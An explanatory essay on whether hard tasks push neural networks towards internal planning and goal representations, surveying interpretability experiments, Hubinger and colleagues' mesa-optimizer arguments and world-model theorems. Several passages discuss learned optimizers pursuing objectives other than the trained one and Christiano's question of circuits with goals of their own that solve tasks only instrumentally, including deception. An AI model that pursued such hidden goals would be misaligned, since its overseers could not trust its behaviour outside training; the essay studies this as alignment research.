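# Do complex tasks force neural networks to develop goal-directed internal computation?

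## What would count as goal-directed computation inside a network?

Goal-directed computation in a neural network is processing that represents an outcome, determines which actions lead to it, and selects actions on that basis. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody specifies the method the network ends up using, and the people who train a network to win games or write text usually cannot tell from its success how it works. Researchers in AI safety and the philosophy of mind therefore disagree about whether a network must use goal-directed computation to do well on a complex enough task or could do so by other means.

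Suppose a neural network always finds its way out of a maze. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and outputs a move. The rule it computes from observation to action is its policy. If the maze never changes, the network may use a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a response, such as turning left at one square and going straight at the next. It may instead apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb that maps features of the input to a response without working out consequences. Keeping one hand on the wall is a heuristic, and it leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. Or the network may plan by tracing paths through the picture, finding one that ends at the exit, and taking its first step. All three methods can succeed every time, so success alone does not show which one the network uses.

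Changing the maze only partly shows whether a network is planning. If a wall is moved, a network that stored a route fails, but one that follows walls and one that plans both still get out. Telling those two apart requires mazes in which they would take different routes, and even then a network with a slightly better rule of thumb might pass the test without planning.

Language models complicate the question further because they can plan in written text. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave commercial models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100. The models typically converted the picture into a grid of text, then enumerated paths step by step in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. With that reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 100. It could still read the pictures, since it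 solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes, but it solved only 2 of 15 in a group with a quarter of the cells walled. The score of 96 is therefore good evidence of search in text but little evidence of search in the network's internal processing.

### How networks learn and compute

Most of the networks in this debate learned in one of two ways. In next-token prediction, the network receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Tokens can also represent other sequences, such as the turns a taxi makes. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts the weights so that actions with better results become more likely. Researchers call reinforcement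 learning model-free when they build no explicit model of the environment into the system.

Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers from the layer before and passes new ones on. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A forward pass is one run from input to output, with no text written in between. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory that every layer reads and updates. Because the layers' results are added together, researchers can break the final output down into contributions from individual components.

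Search takes successive steps, so a network that can run only a few has little room for it. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which fixes the number of successive steps in each forward pass. A recurrent network can keep working on a problem by feeding its internal state back through the same layers. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small recurrent network that revises its solution to a puzzle up to 16 times. On hard Sudoku grids, recurrent networks moved steadily closer to the solution over those rounds, while a plain transformer of broadly similar size stayed at more than 30 wrong cells.

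### From stored responses to a separate objective

A researcher who opens up a successful network might find any of four things, and they make increasingly strong claims on the word "goal-directed".

The least demanding kind of computation is a collection of stored responses and heuristics, which can still be perfectly accurate. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

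More demanding is a world model: information in a system from which one can predict how its environment changes, including under different actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term in much this way and adds that the model need not copy the world in full detail, only the aspects that matter for prediction and control. Li and colleagues set a lower bar, since they ask only for a representation of the world's current state, but they make the bar testable. Split the network into an early part *f*₁, which turns an input *x* into activations *z*, and a late part *f*₂, which turns *z* into the output. The activations contain a model of some aspect *M* of the world if a simple function *g*, typically a linear one, recovers *M* from them:

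*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = *M*.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function can recover *M* from the raw input, the network has not learned anything by containing it. If such a function can recover *M* from the output, the task more or less required the network to compute *M*. *M* must also affect what *f*₂ does. In the maze, finding a record of which squares connect to the exit among the activations would be more interesting than finding the positions of the walls, which the picture already shows.

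An accurate world model inside a network may not be enough to explain how the network navigates. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a transformer that had learned to predict a taxi's next turn from random walks through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a tangled street map from its outputs and concluded that it had not recovered the real one. But Beckmann and colleagues found a highly faithful map of intersections and streets inside the network, and traced the transformer's illegal turns to interference between thousands of closely packed intersection representations. They also found a separate "goal compass", which encodes the direction of the destination and favours legal turns that point that way. When they deleted the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but largely lost the ability to reach distant destinations.

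Planning means choosing actions by working out where they lead relative to a goal, which takes more than a map of the environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements: the system must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. The paper does not specify how the system must make its predictions, so a network without a purpose-built simulator can qualify. Search is planning that generates and compares several candidate actions or paths.

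The strictest criterion is that the network represents an objective separately from the planner that pursues it, so that changing the objective makes the same planner pursue something else. Part of this has been observed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to the maze's layout) tracked the cheese's location. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer to some places. These channels contain a goal representation, meaning an internal state that stands for an outcome and, when changed, redirects behaviour towards another outcome.

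A goal representation does not show that a network is planning. The taxi's compass represents a goal, and when Beckmann and colleagues set it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves with a median error of about 18 degrees. But the compass only gives a bearing and does not compare routes. A heuristic that takes a destination as an input can be redirected in the same way. The four findings therefore do not quite form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it, and planning has to be shown separately from a represented goal.

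### Optimizers and bottle caps

The best-known definition in this area comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The paper uses a bottle cap as an example of something that doesn't meet this definition. The cap's designer searched among possible caps for one that would keep water in the bottle. The cap does this reliably, but it runs no search itself.

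Gradient descent produces a network roughly as a designer produces a bottle cap. It searches for weights that do well at the training task, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. Usually the result is just a network that does the task well. If the network itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, it is a mesa-optimizer, and that objective is its mesa-objective.

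Hubinger and colleagues argue that being an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure" and not of a system's behaviour. An observer can write down an objective that any system's behaviour maximises: score 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Even a bottle cap maximises an objective of this kind. An objective inferred from behaviour, which they call the behavioural objective, therefore doesn't show that anything inside the system pursues it.

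Internal structure also determines how a network behaves outside its training conditions. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's perfect training record which goal it learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate capably to either, depending on that goal.

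The definition leaves some cases unclear. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently. "Explicitly represented" is hard to apply to a network that may spread one quantity over thousands of activations. A network that drafts a single plan, detects a flaw and repairs it would meet Bush and colleagues' criteria, but whether repairing a draft counts as searching a space of options is partly a matter of judgment. Philosophers also disagree about whether being an optimizer makes a system an agent.

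### What "force" could mean

The claim that complex tasks force goal-directed computation might mean that it is logically impossible to do a complex task well without planning. This is false for any task with a finite number of possible inputs (or histories of inputs), because a lookup table with the right entry for each would do as well as any planner. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input independently and so can never be a mesa-optimizer. The table itself doesn't plan, even if something else had to plan in order to fill it in.

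The claim could also be that any system that does the task well within a given size, amount of training data and computing time must plan. These limits rule out a lookup table. A ten-by-ten grid where each cell is either wall or floor has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, about 10³⁰, which is too many to store a row for each or to cover in a training set. The limits do not obviously exclude a very compact heuristic such as wall-following.

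Limits on size and limits on time also favour different kinds of computation. Hubinger and colleagues observe that spelling out every turn through one long maze takes a longer description than a general path-finding algorithm, so a strong preference for short programs might produce a general maze-solver even from a single training maze. But running the algorithm takes time, so a penalty on time favours heuristics learned in advance during training. Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If that is right, some limits would force a network away from internal search.

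The weakest reading is that certain combinations of task, architecture and training method usually produce a planner. Whether they do depends on which networks training can reach, as well as which would score well. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may bring none, so training might never reach a planner even if it would outscore every other network. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Training is also biased towards simple functions, which could make a planner more likely. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gives a formal treatment for world models, in which the outcome depends on how low-complexity bias, the training tasks and the architecture interact.

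The same evidence can be decisive for one of these readings and weak for another. If a single network does a task well without planning, then planning isn't necessary for that task under those limits. Finding one that does plan is only evidence of a tendency, mainly among similar networks, and doesn't show that planning is necessary. The argument that diverse tasks favour search is about what happens under limits and what networks tend to learn, so it doesn't rule out a lookup table that does the same tasks.

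### How researchers look inside

Some tools only read activations. The most common is a probe, a small model trained to predict a given piece of information from them. To test whether a maze network represents the distance to the exit, researchers record its activations on thousands of mazes, train a probe to predict the distance, and test the probe on mazes it has not seen. The logit lens is a shortcut for language models. It applies the network's own final conversion into words to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows which answer ranks highest at that depth. Zhang and colleagues caution that this is an approximation, since intermediate layers may encode information differently from the last one.

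Individual activations are often hard to interpret because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features. It re-expresses the activations using typically 16 to 128 times as many features, and training penalises it for having many of them active at once. Ideally, each feature then represents one recognisable thing. The re-expression is never exact, and small errors can accumulate.

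Other tools, called causal interventions, change an internal activation and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a vector, such as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Mini and colleagues did this with their cheese-tracking channels in 200 mazes. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is evidence that the channels' information about the cheese's location affects the network's moves, though the 11% is a sign that they also carry something else.

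Probing a network's activations without intervening on them gives weak evidence of mechanism, because the network may never use what the probe finds. Li and colleagues point out that the activations could in principle fall into two halves, with a world model in one half and all later layers using only the other. A probe may also succeed just because the output follows a regular pattern. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

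Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the mismatch in a real network that counts objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same positions, but patching changed the answer from one to two, so a researcher using only a probe would have picked the wrong layers.

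The maze results of Rodrigues and Kang look similar at first. A probe could tell from their network's internal state, with about 96% accuracy, whether the network had found a valid path from start to goal, but removing the direction that the probe relied on did no more damage than removing a random one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that the information can remain readable from the rest of the activations after one direction is deleted, so a null result shows only that the network didn't need the information in that particular format. Larger interventions did have effects. Copying one whole component of the state from a different maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. The network clearly depends on that state, but it is still unclear what in the state it depends on.

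An edit that produces a specific, predicted change in behaviour is more informative than damage, since almost any sufficiently rough interference makes a network perform worse. Changing the exit location represented inside the network tests for a goal representation. To test for planning, researchers would change the network's internal prediction that a distant corridor is open, leave the picture and the represented exit unchanged, and check whether the network takes a different turn many steps before reaching the corridor.

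## Why might hard tasks favour internal search over stored responses?

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learned them would gain nothing by searching. Hubinger and colleagues use the game as an example of a task on which training does not favour mesa-optimizers. They argue that training does favour them on more varied and complicated tasks, and on tasks that involve predicting people. They offered these arguments in 2019 as hypotheses, without experiments, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

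### Search and variety

Good policies are rare among all the policies a network could compute. Suppose only one in 1,024 does well enough at some task. Finding one takes ten halvings of the space of policies, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Hubinger and colleagues count each halving as one bit of "optimization power", so guaranteeing a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply all of these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or it can produce a network that supplies some of them itself by searching for a good action each time it runs.

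Whether search or stored responses work better depends on how varied the task is. Stored responses have to cover every situation the network might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that this is why the best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search algorithm. They guessed that a network strong at chess without such an algorithm would have to learn a similar one.

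They put the argument into a toy model. An environment comes in *N* different instances, each of which requires a completely separate policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, and it can spend some of them on giving the network a search procedure. The number of bits of optimization that the network then performs in each instance is *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the number of bits training must spend to get a network capable of that. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go on tuning the network's responses directly. Because every instance needs its own tuning, each gets only an *N*th of those bits. The network's search doesn't have to be divided up, because the network can direct all of it at whichever instance it meets. The total for each instance is therefore

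(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*,

and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest. Training cannot spend more than it has, so *f*(*x*) cannot exceed *P*.

One more bit of search adds a full bit in every instance. The *c* bits of training it takes would otherwise add *c*/*N* to each instance through tuning, so more search is worthwhile as long as the next bit takes fewer than *N* bits of training. If *P* = 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², each further bit takes more training than the last. The slope of *x*² is 2*x*, which reaches *N* when *x* = *N*/2. This is the best amount of search until *x* reaches 10, where the search procedure uses all 100 bits.

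| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits of tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two instances, search adds almost nothing. With 20 or more, all of the training effort goes into search. At 100, the network that searches gets 10 bits per instance, enough to pick the best of about a thousand policies, while the network that relies on tuning gets 1 bit, enough to pick the better of two. Hubinger and colleagues see a parallel in evolution, where the tuning of plants was spread over a huge range of conditions and so produced simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behaviour on the spot.

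### What the toy model assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely separate policy. A thousand mazes with different layouts could count as a thousand instances, but if all their walls connect to the outer boundary, wall-following solves every one, so *N* should be closer to 1 than to 1,000. With *N* = 1, the best *x* is a half, and search raises the total only from 100 to 100.25. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail. The number of situations in a task is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the task favours search. That depends on how many of the situations a shared heuristic could cover, which is hard to know before someone has found the heuristic.

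The model also assumes that the training effort needed to learn search, *f*(*x*), does not depend on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues make this assumption because they see search as a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that the independence won't be complete. But a search procedure has to predict what each action leads to and score the results. The assumption is reasonable in chess, where one set of rules covers every position and a network that has learned those rules can search from any position. If every instance has its own rules, training may have to teach each set separately. Suppose *f*(*x*) is then *N* times *x*². The total becomes 100/*N* − *x*² + *x*, and the best *x* is a half whether *N* is 2 or 400, so more variety no longer leads to more search. The argument is therefore much stronger for many positions in one game than for many different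 games, unless the network can work out the rules of a new game as it plays.

Other simplifications matter less. The model treats a bit of tuning and a bit of search as interchangeable, although in a chess program each makes the other more useful, since the search uses learned heuristics to choose which moves to examine. The formula also omits any limit on how much search a network has time to do, though Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that there must be one. If the network in the example could do at most 2 bits of search, with 100 instances it would get 2 bits from search and 0.96 from tuning. With such a limit, the model predicts that a network with few layers will combine heuristics with shallow search.

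### Search as a short description

The compression argument starts from training's bias towards simple functions. This bias comes partly from the limited number of weights, partly from penalties that developers add, and partly from the architecture. A short procedure can produce the same policy as an enormous list of responses. Chess has a vast number of positions, for example, but tree search guided by heuristics does well in all of them. A network that contains a search procedure is in this sense a compressed version of the policy the search produces. By contrast, a network that must learn random labels for images can only memorise them, because they have no pattern to compress.

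Network size has two opposite effects. A small network has to get as much performance as possible from each weight, which favours compressed policies, but a larger one can represent more kinds of algorithm, including complicated planners. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that evolution had a pressure towards compression that gradient descent lacks. DNA has to be far shorter than a full description of the brain it indirectly specifies, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

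By a rough estimate, a network quickly runs out of room to store a response to every possible input. Alex Altair notes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) that a lookup table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so its size grows exponentially with time. If each observation is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ᵗ sequences of length *t*. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even with only one bit per row, a table outgrows that network at 44 observations, because 2⁴⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹³. With text, it takes only three tokens, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token inputs.

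In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood points out that even an optimally encoded table keeps growing with the number of its entries, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter. The estimate assumes that the table must cover everything that could happen. Tables become impossibly large when starting points vary and chance affects events. In a deterministic world with a single starting point, the same actions always produce the same observations, so a table needs only one row per step.

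A system of realistic size cannot store a complete table of responses for a varied task, although such a table is logically possible, and the philosopher Ned Block based a well-known argument about intelligence on a machine with stored replies. The system could still use heuristics such as wall-following instead of search, because these are compressed policies too. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected that lookup and computation lie on a spectrum. A program might reduce its input to a simple summary, such as the remainder after division by a fixed number, and look up a response to that summary. Such a program can be short and cover every input without ever evaluating the consequences of a response.

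### Predicting people

People often plan, so a network that predicts what they will do or write may have to reason about planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can do this could probably reuse that ability to choose its own outputs. They extend the argument to tasks that aren't about people, as long as people produced the training data.

This is the most speculative of their arguments. One can often predict a chess player's move from what players usually do in similar positions, without repeating the player's calculation. A network that did repeat the calculation would still need another mechanism to apply it to an objective of its own.

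### Pressures towards heuristics

Developers in 2019 typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics, since training can work out a heuristic once and the network can then apply it on every run with almost no computation. A limit on the time for each answer also favours heuristics.

Storing and recalling intermediate results helps overcome that limit, so Hubinger and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be more likely to search. A language model that writes out its reasoning also has this kind of memory, but in the text. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that a network would have less need to learn search if programmers built a search algorithm into the system. Written reasoning may reduce that need in a similar way. GPT-5.5's lower maze score without written reasoning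 would fit this, though it doesn't show what caused the difference.

Search may also be hard for training to reach, since part of a search algorithm might be useless without the rest. Hubinger and colleagues think that much depends on how easily training can get through stretches without improvement. But something like search might develop in useful steps. Predicting the result of a single move could improve a player that relies on heuristics, and predicting two moves could improve it further.

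### Would the smallest circuit search?

Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture about minimal circuits concerns the extreme case of pressure towards economy. It grew out of a question that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed in *Open question* (2018): could the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because this happens to serve them? Christiano suspected not. If part of the circuit computes whether to predict well and the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could replace that part with a fixed "yes". Proving this is difficult, partly because nobody has defined a daemon precisely. A circuit's computations could also be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one.

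Christiano's intuition concerns reasoning about whether to do the task. The 2019 conjecture goes further, because it also excludes search that a circuit uses to do the task. Hubinger, who had published the conjecture with co-authors three months earlier, gave a reason to doubt it in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose the task is to classify an image using a new set of labelled examples each time. A circuit that stores answers has to grow with the number of example sets it covers, while one that runs a learning algorithm can stay about the same size. If the example sets are varied enough, the smallest circuit might run a learning algorithm, which is a search through possible classifiers.

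One commenter replied that search should be compared with a collection of good heuristics, not a table of stored responses. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a direct solution, which would be faster if they had one. The counterexample offered in reply was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what would beat moving downhill step by step. The commenter agreed that no table could handle infinitely many functions but still expected direct heuristics to be fastest on reasonably structured problems. Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's formal proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches. The case for search therefore depends on how convincing the examples are.

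The dispute has limited relevance to ordinary neural networks, because training does not select for the smallest circuit. The architecture fixes how much computation a forward pass contains, and leaving some of it unused has no benefit. Christiano, too, thought the question mattered mainly because it resembles more important ones, since almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong bias towards simplicity.

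### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question applies to any system, whether or not gradient descent produced it. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might be one that has a world model and a goal, and searches for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

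Garrabrant did not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, because filling in the table might require an agent-like search. This version of the claim allows the architecture to appear in a system's history rather than in the system itself, which makes it too easy to satisfy when the question is what a network computes internally. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, and such a definition would presumably also include gradient descent. The claim would then hold for every trained network, even one that contains only heuristics.

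Later versions concentrate on the system itself. John Wentworth, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), treated the question as a candidate for a selection theorem, which would prove that choosing systems for a certain behaviour also selects for a certain structure. Altair's 2024 essay tries to work out what the theorem would have to say. It takes agent-like structure to consist of a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that ranks those outcomes. One then imagines running every possible policy in a varied class of environments and discarding those that do badly or have descriptions longer than some limit *n*. Each surviving policy π has a degree of agent structure, struct(π), between 0 and 1. The theorem would supply a function ε such that

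struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

for every policy no longer than *n* whose performance after *t* steps is within δ of the ideal. If ε shrank towards zero as *t* grew and δ fell, sufficiently good performance over a sufficiently long time would guarantee an agent.

Altair calls this "still not a conjecture", because struct and most of the other terms have no definition yet. The length limit also has to allow at least one genuine agent, since otherwise it might exclude every policy that does well. But it then allows any heuristic shorter than that agent, which only the variety of the environments can eliminate. Altair notes that mazes without loops would not be varied enough to eliminate wall-following. Altair also allows that the answer may be no, and that some policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure. *Agent structure problem*, a short statement from Dovetail, the research group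 Altair belongs to, describes this as potentially useful, since such systems could be reliable and less dangerous than agents.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a world with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each. They prove that an optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world to someone who starts with no knowledge of how it works. A lookup table with one action per state has the same length, so it meets this requirement, and they make no claim about the form the information takes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that good average performance requires predictive internal states and memory, but does not show that it requires search or goals.

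In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026), Winter Cross proved that a sufficiently robust policy must have internal structure that a lookup table lacks. Cross models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time, may change state at each symbol, and outputs the action assigned to its final state. The environment keeps growing, and a policy is more robust the faster its successes grow with it. A lookup table has finitely many rows and takes a default action on every other input, so in the long run its successes grow no faster than those of a machine that always takes that default action. A policy more robust than every machine that always takes the same action therefore can't be a lookup table. It must use at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each, and a machine with finitely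 many states can do this only if its states form at least two distinct loops.

The loops let the machine use patterns that many inputs share, but they aren't planning. A machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has two such loops but doesn't predict anything. Cross accepts that the result is far from showing agent structure, and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might make it possible to prove that a robust policy must contain something like a world model or a search process.

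## What must a capable agent contain, according to the theorems?

Cross left open whether stronger assumptions would force a policy to contain a world model. Several theorems since 2024 show that a policy must contain one if the agent has to do well at many different goals or in many altered environments. An older and better-known theorem relied on a very weak definition of a model, so it only seemed to show the same for any good controller.

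### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied a regulator that responds to events in some system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. The event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how much they vary, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

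If a regulator is one of the best possible, all its responses to a given event lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy. A simpler regulator could therefore keep just one response to each event and do equally well, so the simplest of the best regulators is a fixed mapping from events to responses. Conant and Ashby called this mapping a model of the system, and they concluded that a brain must also model its environment, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

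The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that such a mapping is just a policy in reinforcement learning. The mapping can even be constant. If a closed blind keeps a room equally dark in any weather, a regulator that always closes it reduces the entropy of the room's brightness to zero. This regulator counts as a model of the weather under the 1970 definition, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Nayebi calls constant policies the classic pitfall of the theorem.

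John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem's claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. His version adds an information bottleneck, which can force a regulator to use a real model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a replacement in which the model, which can still be trivial, is part of how an observer interprets a successful agent. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a model among the agent's internal parts.

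### Changed environments

A policy that has to work in only one environment can rely on correlations. Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to take a boat out. Low readings and storms go together, so the agent does well whether or not it has information about what causes what. If somebody tampers with the barometer, an agent that relied on the correlation will misjudge when it is safe to go out.

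Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes how variables affect one another, if it can keep its regret below a fixed bound after each of a sufficiently large set of interventions. These interventions change the process that generates what the agent encounters, for example by changing how one variable is distributed. An optimal agent's causal model must be exact. The proof recovers the model from the policies the agent adopts after different interventions.

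### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain a model of the world if it can pursue a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to it.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always observes its current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

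The agent's policy takes in a goal and the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states immediately, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of *n* such sub-goals, in a fixed order, has depth *n*. A composite goal consists of several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot can satisfy its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

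The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door with probability 0.7 on each attempt, and somebody wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. They tell it to make ten attempts and to bet on the result with its first action. If it starts with action *a*, it achieves the goal when at most *k* attempts succeed, and if it starts with action *b*, when more than *k* succeed. The robot can't influence the door, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely result and then keep returning to the door until it has made ten attempts.

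When *k* is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so an optimal robot starts with *b*. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it starts with *a*. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65 for the door. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but only where neither bet is much better than the other. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has to switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

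Each attempt involves two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and trying it and one for the result, and the opening bet adds another. Ten attempts therefore correspond to a depth of 21. For a goal depth of *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51, this is √(0.5/(50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105. Quadrupling *n* − 1 halves the error.

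| Depth (*n*) | Attempts | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| 1,801 | 900 | 0.018 | 0.053 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best policy must still contain a fairly accurate model if it maintains that level of success at a depth of 1,801. But an agent may ignore rare events. When *P* is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 201, the largest error is about 0.0105, which is more than *P* itself, so the agent may act as if the event were impossible. When *P* is exactly 0 or 1, the largest error is zero, so in an environment without chance the agent's policy must reflect the rules exactly.

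A model of this kind may still lack some of the causal information in Richens and Everitt's result. If the barometer and the weather change in the same step, the probability of moving from one state to another does not show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that doing well in changed environments requires strictly more information than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

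The theorem also depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next state without its policy revealing anything about how likely any transition is. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons that might light a lamp can press the left one whether it works 90% of the time or 2% of the time, as long as the right one is no more likely to work.

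Richens and colleagues tested their recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still worked fairly well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth up to 50. Even deeper goals helped very little, presumably because the agents' estimates were imperfect.

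These agents learned an explicit model of the environment and computed their policy from it. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover an agent's world model from its choices alone, even when the agent breaks the theorem's assumptions, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' guarantee is empty if the agent always fails at even one goal. Nayebi therefore assumes only that the agent's average regret over the either-or goals is low, and also allows policies that choose actions at random.

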